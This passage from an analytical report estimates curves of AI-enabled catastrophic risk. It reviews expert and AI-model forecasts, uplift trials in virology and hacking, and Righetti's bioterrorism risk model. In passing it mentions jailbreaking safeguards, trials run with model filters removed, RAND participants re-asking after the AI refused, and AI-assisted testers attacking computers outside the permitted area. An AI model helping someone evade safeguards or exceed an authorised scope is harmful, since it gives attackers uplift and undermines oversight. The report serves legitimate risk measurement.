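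In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, estimated risk fell. The simulated experts reasoned that unreliable AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But the fall also came from how they expressed uncertainty. For example, a factor with a most likely value of 10 and a possible range of 1–40 has a mean of 13.5 under the PERT formula. If a simulated expert keeps the most likely value at 10 but narrows the range to 8–12, the mean drops to 10. The factor falls by 26% even though the expert hasn't judged that AI made the attackers worse, and four such falls would cut the total by 70%. Asking the same experts to estimate the baseline as well as the uplifted values would remove much of this effect.

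Murray and colleagues also found no single source of uplift. In some scenarios AI mainly increased the number of attackers, and in others their chance of success or the damage they did. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, because the simulated experts thought that more attacks would raise the risk of getting caught. The study also found little sign that AI would let ransomware gangs move from targeting small firms to targeting large ones. The simulated experts' estimates were close to those of human experts for probabilities but not for quantities, so these comparisons between factors are less reliable than comparisons between the steps of an attack.

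### Putting defences into the model

For their curves, Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full use of the AI system and that defences stay as they are. They leave out safeguards because, they argue, determined attackers could get around most of those in place at the time, and they leave out new defences because they think attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. If either assumption is wrong, the curves are too high.

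SaferAI represents each attack as a Bayesian network in which AI ability affects how many attackers there are, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Jackson and colleagues also use a Bayesian network in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, but theirs includes the target's defences, so AI ability can affect risk through the defender as well as the attacker.

A hypothetical example shows what this adds. Suppose half of all firms have good automated detection, and an attack succeeds 2% of the time against them and 10% of the time against the rest. The overall chance of success is 6%. If AI doubles the attackers' chances against both kinds of firm, it rises to 12%. But if AI also makes detection cheap enough for 90% of firms to have it, the overall chance is

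0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 20% = 5.6%

Attackers have become twice as effective against every firm, yet the risk is slightly lower than before. A model with fixed defences would show only the doubling in attackers' effectiveness.

Asking specialists about two levels of defence for every factor would double each person's sets of estimates from 50 to 100, and we still wouldn't know how quickly firms adopt better defences. A reasonable compromise would be to add defences only to the steps where they make the most difference. SaferAI's network could be extended in this way, and its researchers suggest adding a factor for the chance that attackers can get past an AI system's safeguards.

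### Asking for the total instead

A more basic objection is that specialists might do better if they were given a description of an AI system and asked how much damage it would cause in a year, because they could then consider anything they thought important. If attacks became very profitable, many more criminals might take them up. If losses grew, firms would spend more on security, and governments might step in. Attackers would also run out of easy targets. A fixed formula that multiplies attackers, attempts, success and damage leaves out most of these reactions, even if every factor is estimated carefully.

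Combining specialists' answers with the researcher's formula can also hide disagreement. The specialists may agree on each narrow question and still disagree about the total, because they think the factors interact in different ways.

SaferAI's researchers reply that specialists find narrow questions easier to think about. Two people may answer a broad question differently because they are imagining different attacks. Breaking the attack into steps gets everyone to consider the same one, so any remaining disagreement is more likely to be about the facts, and readers can see which number it concerns. Unlike a single total, the breakdown also shows which factors contribute most to the risk. Some older research found that breaking a quantity into parts improves people's estimates, but SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that the finding may not apply to models like theirs.

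The pilot supports part of this reply. It showed that the main disagreement was about whether puzzles resemble real attacks, which a question about total damage might never have revealed. But two specialists misread even that narrow question, so asking a narrow question does not guarantee that everyone has the same thing in mind.

Multiplying many narrow estimates can also compound a single disagreement. In the pilot, group A's average on the fourth puzzle was 1.77 times group B's. If the same disagreement about what puzzles mean affected five steps of an attack equally, the groups' estimates for the whole attack would differ by a factor of 1.77⁵, or about 17, and one disagreement would look like five. Asking directly what puzzles mean, and calculating a separate curve for each answer, would show readers how much the estimates depend on that belief.

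There is therefore a stronger case for using decomposition to find out why people disagree than for using it to get an accurate total. SaferAI's researchers would like to collect both direct and decomposed estimates and compare them. The comparison would be most useful if one group of specialists predicted the total for a loss that someone will later measure, such as next year's ransomware payments, and a separate group predicted its parts. If the direct estimates were consistently closer, researchers could use them to set the height of the curve and use the detailed models to explain where the risk comes from.

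## Forecasts of catastrophe conditional on AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, asks forecasters how likely a catastrophe is, then asks again on the assumption that AI reaches some level of ability. The second answer estimates the total risk at that level, which gives one point on a risk curve without a formula for attackers, attempts and damage.

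### Epidemics and a virology test

In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. In the study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again for thirteen scenarios in which AI had reached some level of ability by early 2026.

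The median expert put the yearly risk of catastrophe at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to troubleshoot failed laboratory experiments. The estimate rose by a similar amount when experts assumed AI had some of the other abilities, and the superforecasters' answers were much like the experts'.

These results are closer to thirteen graphs with two points each than to one curve. The graphs start at the same point, but there is no common scale for placing the thirteen abilities along a single axis. The order of the risk estimates is also slightly odd. The median expert expected a risk of 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesize live influenza virus, a little less than if AI succeeded on the troubleshooting test, even though making a virus seems much closer to causing an epidemic. With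 46 people, this may be noise, or the experts may have thought that an AI system able to pass the test would also help skilled biologists.

In the influenza scenario, the experts expected the risk to fall from 1.25% to 0.4% if two safeguards were in place. AI companies would keep the weights of leading models private and protect the models against "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into answering forbidden requests), and the law would require sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. Together these safeguards would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added. In the notation R(*c*, *z*), changing *z* would undo most of the effect of raising *c*.

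Both groups expected the abilities to arrive later than they did. Most participants thought AI would not match the top virology team until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested this and found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. A mistake about dates doesn't make a risk curve wrong, because the curve shows the risk at a given level of capability, not when AI will reach it. But the early arrival did provide a kind of test of the 1.5% forecast.

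### The averaging check

Conditional forecasts have to fit together with unconditional ones. If *U* is the catastrophe and *C* is the capability condition, then

P(*U*) = P(*C*) × P(*U* | *C*) + P(not *C*) × P(*U* | not *C*)

Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.3% overall and 1.5% given *C* can't think *C* is more than 20% likely, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. If they think *C* is 10% likely, they must put the risk without *C* at about 0.17%. For them, the ability therefore multiplies the risk by nine, not by five as the ratio of 1.5% to 0.3% would suggest.

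Experts who expected the ability after 2030 could easily pass this check. But once o3 had met the condition, anyone who still believed the 1.5% should have raised their overall estimate to about that level. A later survey suggests that forecasters in general did not. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists again gave a median risk of 0.3% for 2028. The survey used a slightly broader definition, which also covered outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage.

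The two surveys had different samples, and a group's medians need not satisfy the formula even when each member's answers do. Still, success on the test plausibly alarmed people less once it had happened and no epidemic had followed. The original 1.5% may have reflected the risk people expected in a world where AI was improving shockingly fast, more than the risk they saw in that one ability.

Parry and colleagues also collected estimates that come closer to forming a curve. A laboratory trial had measured how many novices could complete three tasks involved in making a virus, with and without AI. The researchers asked what the outbreak risk would be if a 2026 repeat of the trial gave various results. The median answer was 0.3% if 5% of the novices with AI succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. These points lie almost on a straight line, with risk rising by about 0.02 percentage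 points for each extra percentage point in the success rate.

This axis measures what people manage to do with AI's help, so it is less open to dispute than a benchmark score. But after seeing the first trial's results, the forecasters expected a success rate of only 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. At 11%, the risk on the curve is about 0.4%. Most of the curve therefore covers success rates higher than they expected to see this decade.

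### AI models as forecasters

Human panels tire of answering hundreds of questions, and their answers go out of date. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard of AI models' forecasts. The institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes weekly runs in which each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources it finds, and submits probabilities with a short rationale.

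The institute uses the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with at most one per model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the median of the four models' 10 September forecasts for a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity, with AI as the proximate cause. The institute had put a similar question to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in May and June. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel also answered for two scenarios: a slow one, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

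| Chance of an AI catastrophe | AI models (AIRO) | Human experts | Experts, slow progress | Experts, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 2% | 10% |

For 2050, the AI models' figure is three times the human experts' and higher even than the one the experts gave for rapid progress.

Agreement among AI models would be weak evidence that the higher figure is right. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models for the chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The middle 90% of the models' answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for AI researchers asked the same question. Kauk thinks the models probably repeat what people have written, including published surveys,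 in which case their answers would amount to far fewer than 241 independent opinions. AIRO's models do their own research and agree less closely, with forecasts for 2050 ranging from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

Kauk also found that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher risk estimates. The estimate for a typical model rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. AIRO uses the top-scoring models, so it will replace them as stronger ones appear. Its forecasts might then rise because of the new models rather than because of events in the world. Having an outgoing model and its replacement answer the same questions in the same week would distinguish these two causes.

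### A slope at one point

AIRO is the closest thing yet to a regularly updated measurement of a risk curve. Each model first forecasts the highest score that any AI system will have on the Epoch index in six months. It then forecasts the probability of catastrophe if that score is above its median forecast and if it is below.

In September, the median forecast for 10 March 2027 was a score of 176, ten points above GPT-6 Astra's. The forecast risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 when each model assumed its own 75th-percentile score, which it gave a 25% chance of being exceeded. That increase would take a risk of 0.47% to about 0.67%.

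The reported factor shows roughly how steep the curve is near one point, but very little about the rest of it. Suppose the 75th percentile is three points above the median, and treat the unconditional forecast as the risk at the median. A system 20 points above the median then carries 3.8 times the median risk if each point on the index adds the same amount of risk, or 10.4 times if each point multiplies it by a constant. Both curves fit the reported factor, as would one with a sudden step further along. The four models also assumed four different scores, so the factor can't be assigned to an exact position on the axis.

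The forecast also runs to the end of 2030, almost four years after the score in March 2027. A high score in March suggests that AI will keep improving quickly, so the forecast includes the risk from the more capable systems that would follow. The factor of 1.42 reflects how much a high score raises the forecast risk over the whole period, not how dangerous a system with that score would be.

The averaging check can narrow down the shape a little. Suppose a model's forecast of the index score follows a bell curve, and each extra point multiplies the risk by the same factor. If *b* is the rise in the natural logarithm of risk for each standard deviation of the score, then

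risk at the 75th percentile ÷ unconditional risk = e^(0.674*b* − *b*²/2)

If risk compounds with progress and the forecast scores follow a bell curve, the risk at the 75th percentile can be at most 1.26 times the average. A steeper curve raises the risk at that percentile, but it also raises the average, because of the small chance of a very high score. The reported ratio is 1.42, which is over the limit. A straight line fits better, with risk at the 25th percentile about 0.58 times the average. So the risk may not compound in this range, the scores may not follow a bell curve, or the AI models' answers may be inconsistent. Comparing each model's answers at several percentiles would show which.

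### What the human panels add

The expert panel's two scenarios are much further apart than AIRO's two scores, so they give more information about the curve as a whole. The institute describes the increase in forecast risk from slow to rapid progress as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

Averaging the forecasts gives a rough third point, for moderate progress. *Introducing LEAP*, a post about the panel, reports that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress 28%, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. For the conditional risks, weighted by these chances, to average 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, the risk under moderate progress would have to be about 0.1% by 2030 and 1.2% by 2050. Both are barely above the figures for slow progress, so the curve would stay nearly flat between slow and moderate progress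 and then climb steeply.

That shape is suggestive but fragile, because the calculation combines average weights from one survey with median risks from another. A reader also disputed the weights, because the question had asked what share of the panel would, in 2030, pick each scenario as the best match, and that share is not quite the same as the scenario's probability. If the weight on rapid progress were 15% instead of 23%, with the difference going to the moderate scenario, the moderate risk by 2030 would more than double, to 0.22%.

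*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's reasons, and answer again. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 types of AI risk over three rounds. Assuming business as usual, they gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. They gave AI with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance. With pragmatic safeguards, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

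These figures are far higher than the expert panel's 0.3% by 2030, mostly because Saeri and colleagues count 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, while the panel was considering the deaths of more than 800 million people. But the two groups seem to disagree even after allowing for this. The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031, which together imply a chance of about 16% by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a higher probability to a single type of risk, even though their threshold was the same for financial losses and far higher for deaths. They could also count intangible harms, such as the collapse of democratic norms, which may explain part of the gap.

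The Delphi figures can't be placed on a risk curve because each gives a level of risk without a corresponding level of AI capability. The experts considered two levels of safeguards, and in both scenarios each expert assumed whatever AI progress they expected. One expert might answer 20% because they expect superhuman AI that is mostly safe, and another because they expect modestly capable AI that is very dangerous. Asking each expert to forecast the Epoch index too would have helped distinguish these views. Saeri and colleagues warn that the percentages summarize what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

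### Conditional forecasts and causal effects

A risk curve is supposed to hold everything except AI ability fixed, but a conditional forecast does not. A forecaster who learns that ability has reached *c* should also revise their beliefs about everything else, *z*:

P(harm | *c*) = sum over *z* of R(*c*, *z*) × P(*z* | *c*)

The causal effect of raising ability, with the rest of the world left alone, uses the same weights at every *c*:

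risk after setting ability to *c* = sum over *z* of R(*c*, *z*) × P(*z*)

A high score on the Epoch index would also be evidence about other things that affect risk. Companies would probably have invested more, which suggests faster progress later and so a higher risk than the score alone would produce. Defenders would probably have better tools, which suggests a lower risk. Policy could raise or lower the risk, since governments may have been lax until then or may be about to step in.

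These links can make the curve slope even if ability has no effect on risk. Suppose heavy and light investment are equally likely. The chance of a high score is 80% with heavy investment and 20% with light investment. The risk of catastrophe is 2% with heavy investment and 1% with light investment, whatever the score. A forecaster should then put the risk at 1.8% after seeing a high score and 1.2% after seeing a low one, even though lowering the score would not prevent any catastrophes.

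The median expert on the panel expected Americans to report $25 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2026 if AI progress is slow through 2030, and $31 billion if it is rapid. AI capabilities in 2030 can't cause fraud in 2026, so the forecasts differ because rapid progress by 2030 would mean that AI was probably already improving quickly in 2026. For 2031, the forecasts are $46 billion and $70 billion, and the gap reflects both this kind of inference and any additional harm caused by more capable AI.

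Someone who watches the index for warning signs needs the conditional forecast, since it shows how worried to be if March's score is high. A government deciding whether to delay a model needs the causal effect, because a delay wouldn't change past investment or existing defences. Forecasters could get closer to the causal effect if researchers told them what to assume about investment, policy and defences, as the biological study did for safeguards.

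### Which milestones would change people's minds

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used conditional forecasts to find the events that would most change people's views on AI risk, whether or not those events would cause harm. A conditional tree starts from a final outcome, here human extinction from AI by 2100, then branches back through earlier events and records how far each would raise or lower the forecast. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters and turned their suggestions into 75 precise questions.

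They ranked the questions by value of information, which is the amount by which a forecaster expects the answer to change their forecast:

value of information = P(*C*) × *D*(*C*) + P(not *C*) × *D*(not *C*)

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the new forecast is from the old one. Dividing the result by the forecaster's total uncertainty about extinction gives the expected share of that uncertainty that the answer would remove.

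For eight superforecasters, most of them sceptical about AI risk, the most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective. The answer would remove 6.3% of their uncertainty on average. Learning whether machines had matched human intelligence by 2050 would remove only 0.14% of their uncertainty, compared with 4.2% for experts who were worried about AI. For those experts, the most informative question was whether anyone would have built an aligned general AI by 2070, which would remove 14.7%.

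The sceptics would therefore draw a nearly flat curve of extinction risk against general ability, while the worried experts would draw one with a clear slope. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that governments that mostly track capabilities and investment may overvalue them as warning signs of extinction. However, only eight superforecasters and eleven experts provided these judgements.

By the same measure, AIRO's factor is small. If a forecaster starts at 0.47% and would move to 1.42 times that after a high index score, or to 0.58 times that after an equally likely low one, learning the score would remove only about 1.4% of the forecaster's uncertainty.

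At first, the forecasters often failed a version of the averaging check. Their answers implied that reaching the milestone and then going extinct was more likely than going extinct at all. For example, someone might give a 50% chance of reaching the milestone, a 10% chance of extinction if it is reached, and a 3% chance of extinction overall, although the first two numbers imply at least 5%. McCaslin and colleagues say that nobody knows whether people are accurate at conditional forecasting. Testing this is difficult because a forecast for slow progress can't be scored if progress turns out to be rapid.

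### How good the forecasters have been

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters tried to change each other's minds about threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* analyses the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known. On four questions about AI benchmarks and competitions, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. The biggest surprise was AI's gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%.

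More recent forecasts also underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did better but still expected it to be slower than it was. Only the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it, and only slightly. Todd, who is more bullish than most, expected AI to score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

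Forecasts only a year ahead have sometimes been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for the end-of-2025 FrontierMath score was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The clear miss was Cybench, the hacking benchmark SaferAI used for its risk curves, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

Forecasters, however, overestimated how much AI would help people in a laboratory. Before the trial that Parry and colleagues studied, the median forecaster expected 27% of novices with AI to complete the three tasks, but only about 5% did. Virologists were the least accurate, at 40%, and superforecasters the most accurate, at 16%. This was only one trial, but if the pattern is general, people expect dangerous levels of ability to arrive too late and overestimate how dangerous those levels are. The two errors would partly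 cancel in a forecast of risk by a given date, but a curve of risk against ability would be too high.

The tournament does little to show whose long-run estimates to trust. Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on the risks to humanity by 2100. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen. Forecasters can score well on such questions by habitually expecting no change, even if they cannot tell a 0.3% risk from a 1.5% one.

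Forecasters can't easily learn that difference from experience either. If the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic is 0.3%, the chance of ten years without one is 97%. If the risk is 1.5%, the chance is still 86%. Weather forecasters learn within days whether they were wrong, but someone who is wrong by a factor of five about epidemics would probably see nothing to correct them in a decade. AI forecasters have the same problem. In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's forecasting benchmark, but a benchmark can only score questions whose answers have become known.

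## Controlled trials of what AI adds

Forecasters may wait decades to learn whether their estimates of epidemic risk were right, but a trial can show within weeks how much AI helps people with one part of the work. In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without an AI system and compare the results. People who choose to use AI may differ in skill or motivation from those who don't. With enough participants, random assignment spreads these differences fairly evenly between the groups, so a large gap in their results probably comes from the AI.

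In an early trial in 2024, OpenAI gave 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students written tasks related to biological threats, and found that AI gave only small gains, which chance could explain. Later trials have been longer or more realistic. In biology, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a laboratory, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested them on written and computer tasks. In cybersecurity, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) tested people with limited skill, and *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested people with experience of penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission).

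| Trial | Participants | AI | Main result | Effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Leading models of mid-2025 | 5.2% finished three laboratory tasks with AI, 6.6% without | 0.79 times as likely (0.24–2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Leading models of mid-2025 | Over 17% of answers right with AI, about 5% without | Odds 4.16 times as high (2.63–6.87) |
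| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 novices and technical users | Leading models up to August 2025 | On the easiest attack, 18 points more novices finished with AI | Mostly not statistically significant |
| Yu and colleagues | 40 testers in 20 pairs | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, run through Claude Code | 65% got into the internal network with AI, 15% without | 50 points more (roughly 20–70) |

The last interval is a rough calculation that ignores the pairing.

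### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran their trial for Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. Over eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet. The others could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

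Because there were so few successes, the interval is wide, ranging from AI making success four times less likely to making it 2.6 times more likely. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The other results lean towards a modest benefit. 69% of people with AI succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55% of those without it, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group got that far. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it is weaker evidence than their planned comparison,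 but it makes a very large effect from these models unlikely.

The effect was much larger on written problems. Zhang and colleagues gave novices eight sets of biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were about three and a half times as accurate as those without it. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without, and experts without AI scored 22%.

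The two studies used much the same models, so better AI can't explain the difference. Someone answering a written question can copy the model's answer, but someone in a laboratory has to notice when the model is wrong and carry out the work by hand. In Active Site's study, participants with AI asked for materials sooner than those without it but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what a technique looks like.

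In Zhang and colleagues' study, the ten participants without a science background alternated between working with and without AI, so their assignment wasn't random. On one long virology task, where everyone received the key research paper at the start, people with AI scored 53%, compared with 58% for those without it. Some of the uplift on written tasks may therefore come from AI helping people find the right source, in which case it would be smaller for anyone who already had that source.

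Anthropic describes trials of experts on written tasks in its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. In a trial of Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with doctorates scored 1.97 times as high on a virology task with the model as with the internet alone. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview, experts scored 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without, though even the best plans were not fully workable. AI therefore appears to help experts with written tasks too, but these results don't show how much it would help them in a laboratory.

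### Breaking into networks

In a RAND trial commissioned by the UK AI Security Institute, Aguirre and colleagues asked participants to attempt three simulated attacks from beginning to end. Almost nobody finished the harder ones, with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical skills, but most of the estimates were not statistically significant. Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift, because AI gave people the basic skills or motivation to carry on.

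Yu and colleagues found a much larger effect. They paired 40 testers by experience and randomly gave one member of each pair an AI agent, a system that can run commands itself. Each person had eight hours to find weaknesses in an identical network, and the researchers awarded more points for more serious weaknesses. The average score was 66 with AI and 27 without, and the person with AI did better in 18 of the 20 pairs. The highest score, 158, went to someone working without AI.

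When the researchers ran the agent alone, it scored 76, higher than the average for people using it. However, it never got into the internal network, while 13 of the 20 people with AI did. Human direction seems to explain this difference, since testers often chose the next target or told the agent to look again at one that had blocked it. An agent's score when working alone can therefore be a poor guide to what a person could do with it.

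We can't tell how much of the difference between the two hacking trials comes from newer AI. Yu and colleagues' participants also had more relevant experience than most of RAND's, used an agent rather than a chatbot, and could earn points without completing a whole attack.

### From one point to a slope

A trial gives one point on a risk curve, for particular models, people and tasks. To find the slope, researchers have to repeat the same trial with successive models. RAND's trial and Yu and colleagues' differ in more than the AI they tested, so the steep rise in uplift from one result to the other doesn't isolate the effect of better AI.

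RAND came closer to measuring a slope when it reran its own challenges with Claude Code, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6 (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, whereas people with 2025 chatbots had almost never solved the harder ones in eight hours. The retest had no human participants and no control group, so it didn't measure uplift directly. But if novices can install and start the agent, as RAND expects, uplift on the hardest challenges has risen from almost nothing to almost the maximum in less than a year. The increase may be smaller for real attacks, because the targets had no active defenders.

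Estimating a slope also takes more participants than estimating a single point. Suppose a trial has 75 people in each group and about 10% succeed. The uplift estimate then has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The change in uplift between two such trials has a standard error of about 7 points, so researchers couldn't reliably distinguish a change of less than about 14 points from no change. Halving that margin would take four times as many people.

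Results also take time to appear. Active Site's trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published it the following February. RAND published its trial in May 2026, more than nine months after the newest models used in it came out. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes a UK AI Security Institute estimate that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the newest models available when RAND published could handle cyber tasks about four times as long as the models in its trial could.

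### Who takes part, and what they may do

A trial's results depend on how well people use the model as well as on the model itself. Zhang and colleagues found that AI systems working alone often outscored novices who had access to them, so the novices must sometimes have ignored or spoiled good answers. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports that people who knew little about hacking but a lot about AI did well in a competition, while people with moderate hacking skill and little experience of AI solved few challenges. The comparison was not randomized, but it suggests that uplift could rise as people get used to AI, even if the models stay the same.

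People who use AI more don't necessarily use it well. In Yu and colleagues' trial, people who used the model more tended to score higher. In Active Site's trial, heavier users were not clearly more successful at growing cells, and 40% of participants with access to AI never uploaded a photograph for a model to check. Active Site had given everyone only four hours of training in using AI.

The trials also differed in their safeguards. Active Site removed some of them, and Yu and colleagues chose a model that would rarely refuse. In RAND's trial, the AI refused requests from half the people using it, and 40% of those people had to ask at least three more times. RAND's results therefore apply to AI with safeguards and belong on a different curve from Active Site's.

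Ethics limits what researchers can test. Active Site used a virus not known to cause disease, supplied the laboratory and materials, and split the work into separate tasks. Real attackers would have to set up a laboratory and avoid the police. Hacking trials also need boundaries, and AI can make people more likely to cross them. In Yu and colleagues' trial, 15 of the 20 testers with AI acted against computers outside the permitted area, compared with 2 of the 20 without it.

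### From laboratory success to expected deaths

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, shows how to turn a trial result into an estimate of risk. Luca Righetti, who wrote the report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, considers attacks by one to five people acting without a state or terrorist organization, who try to start an epidemic that kills at least 10,000. His model multiplies six inputs:

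expected yearly deaths = people with the means × laboratory success × success outside the laboratory × intent × chance of an epidemic × deaths in an epidemic

"Intent" is the chance that a capable person spends at least a month of a given year trying. Righetti estimates the first four inputs separately for three groups.

| Input, without AI help | Laboratory biologists with doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
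|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could also succeed outside a laboratory | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |

He estimates that an attack would have a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, and that an epidemic would kill about 2.5 million people. Multiplying his central values gives a yearly epidemic risk of about 0.17%. More than two-thirds of that risk comes from the biologists, though the graduates outnumber them by more than a hundred to one.

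Righetti then supposes a trial finds that AI enables an extra 10% of graduates to make an influenza virus, and that AI can also help design satisfactory attack plans. He raises his estimates of laboratory success from 1% to 11% for graduates, from 20% to 40% for biologists, and from 0.1% to 1% for the general public. He also doubles his estimates of intent among graduates and the general public, but leaves success outside the laboratory unchanged.

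Making the changes one at a time shows where the extra risk comes from. Raising only the graduates' laboratory success, the part a trial could measure, takes the yearly risk from 0.17% to 0.57%. Also raising the other two groups' success takes the risk to 0.81%, and then doubling intent takes it to 1.38%. Almost half of the added risk therefore comes from an assumption about how many people would try.

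Righetti's own figures come from a computer simulation that draws each input from a range, so they differ slightly. The yearly risk rises from 0.15% (90% interval 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.0% (0.15% to 13%), and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. He values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million each. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the report gave median risks of 0.1% and 0.6%.

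Active Site's result suggests that mid-2025 models were below Righetti's 10-point threshold. A rough 95% interval for the difference between its groups runs from 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. The trial used a different virus from the one in Righetti's scenario and lasted eight weeks rather than three months, but Parry and colleagues report that most forecasters thought success on the trial's tasks would correlate closely with the ability to make influenza.

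The length of a trial matters because Righetti thinks few attackers would persist for long. He estimates that only about a third of those who spend one month trying would continue for three months, and 8% for a year. Without AI, most of the graduates' expected successes come from those who persist for at least a year. AI could therefore add a lot of risk by speeding up progress in the first few months. A short trial is a reasonable way to look for that effect, but it would miss help that only makes a difference later.

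Anyone putting a trial result into Righetti's model also has to decide whether AI adds percentage points to the success rate or multiplies it. Suppose a trial found that AI doubled success from 7% to 14%. Adding seven points to the model's 1% would raise the yearly risk to 0.45%, but doubling the 1% would raise it only to 0.21%. The trial result alone isn't enough to tell which is right, because participants without AI succeeded much more often than the model assumes for graduates in general.

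### The number of people who would try

The next table shows the results of changing one input at a time to either end of Righetti's 90% range. Each change applies to all three groups at once, and the other inputs stay at their central values for the case without AI.

| Input | Yearly risk at the low end | Yearly risk at the high end |
|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 0.06% | 0.43% |
| Laboratory success | 0.03% | 0.49% |
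| Success outside the laboratory | 0.09% | 0.29% |
| Intent | 0.02% | 2.0% |
| Chance of an epidemic | 0.09% | 0.35% |

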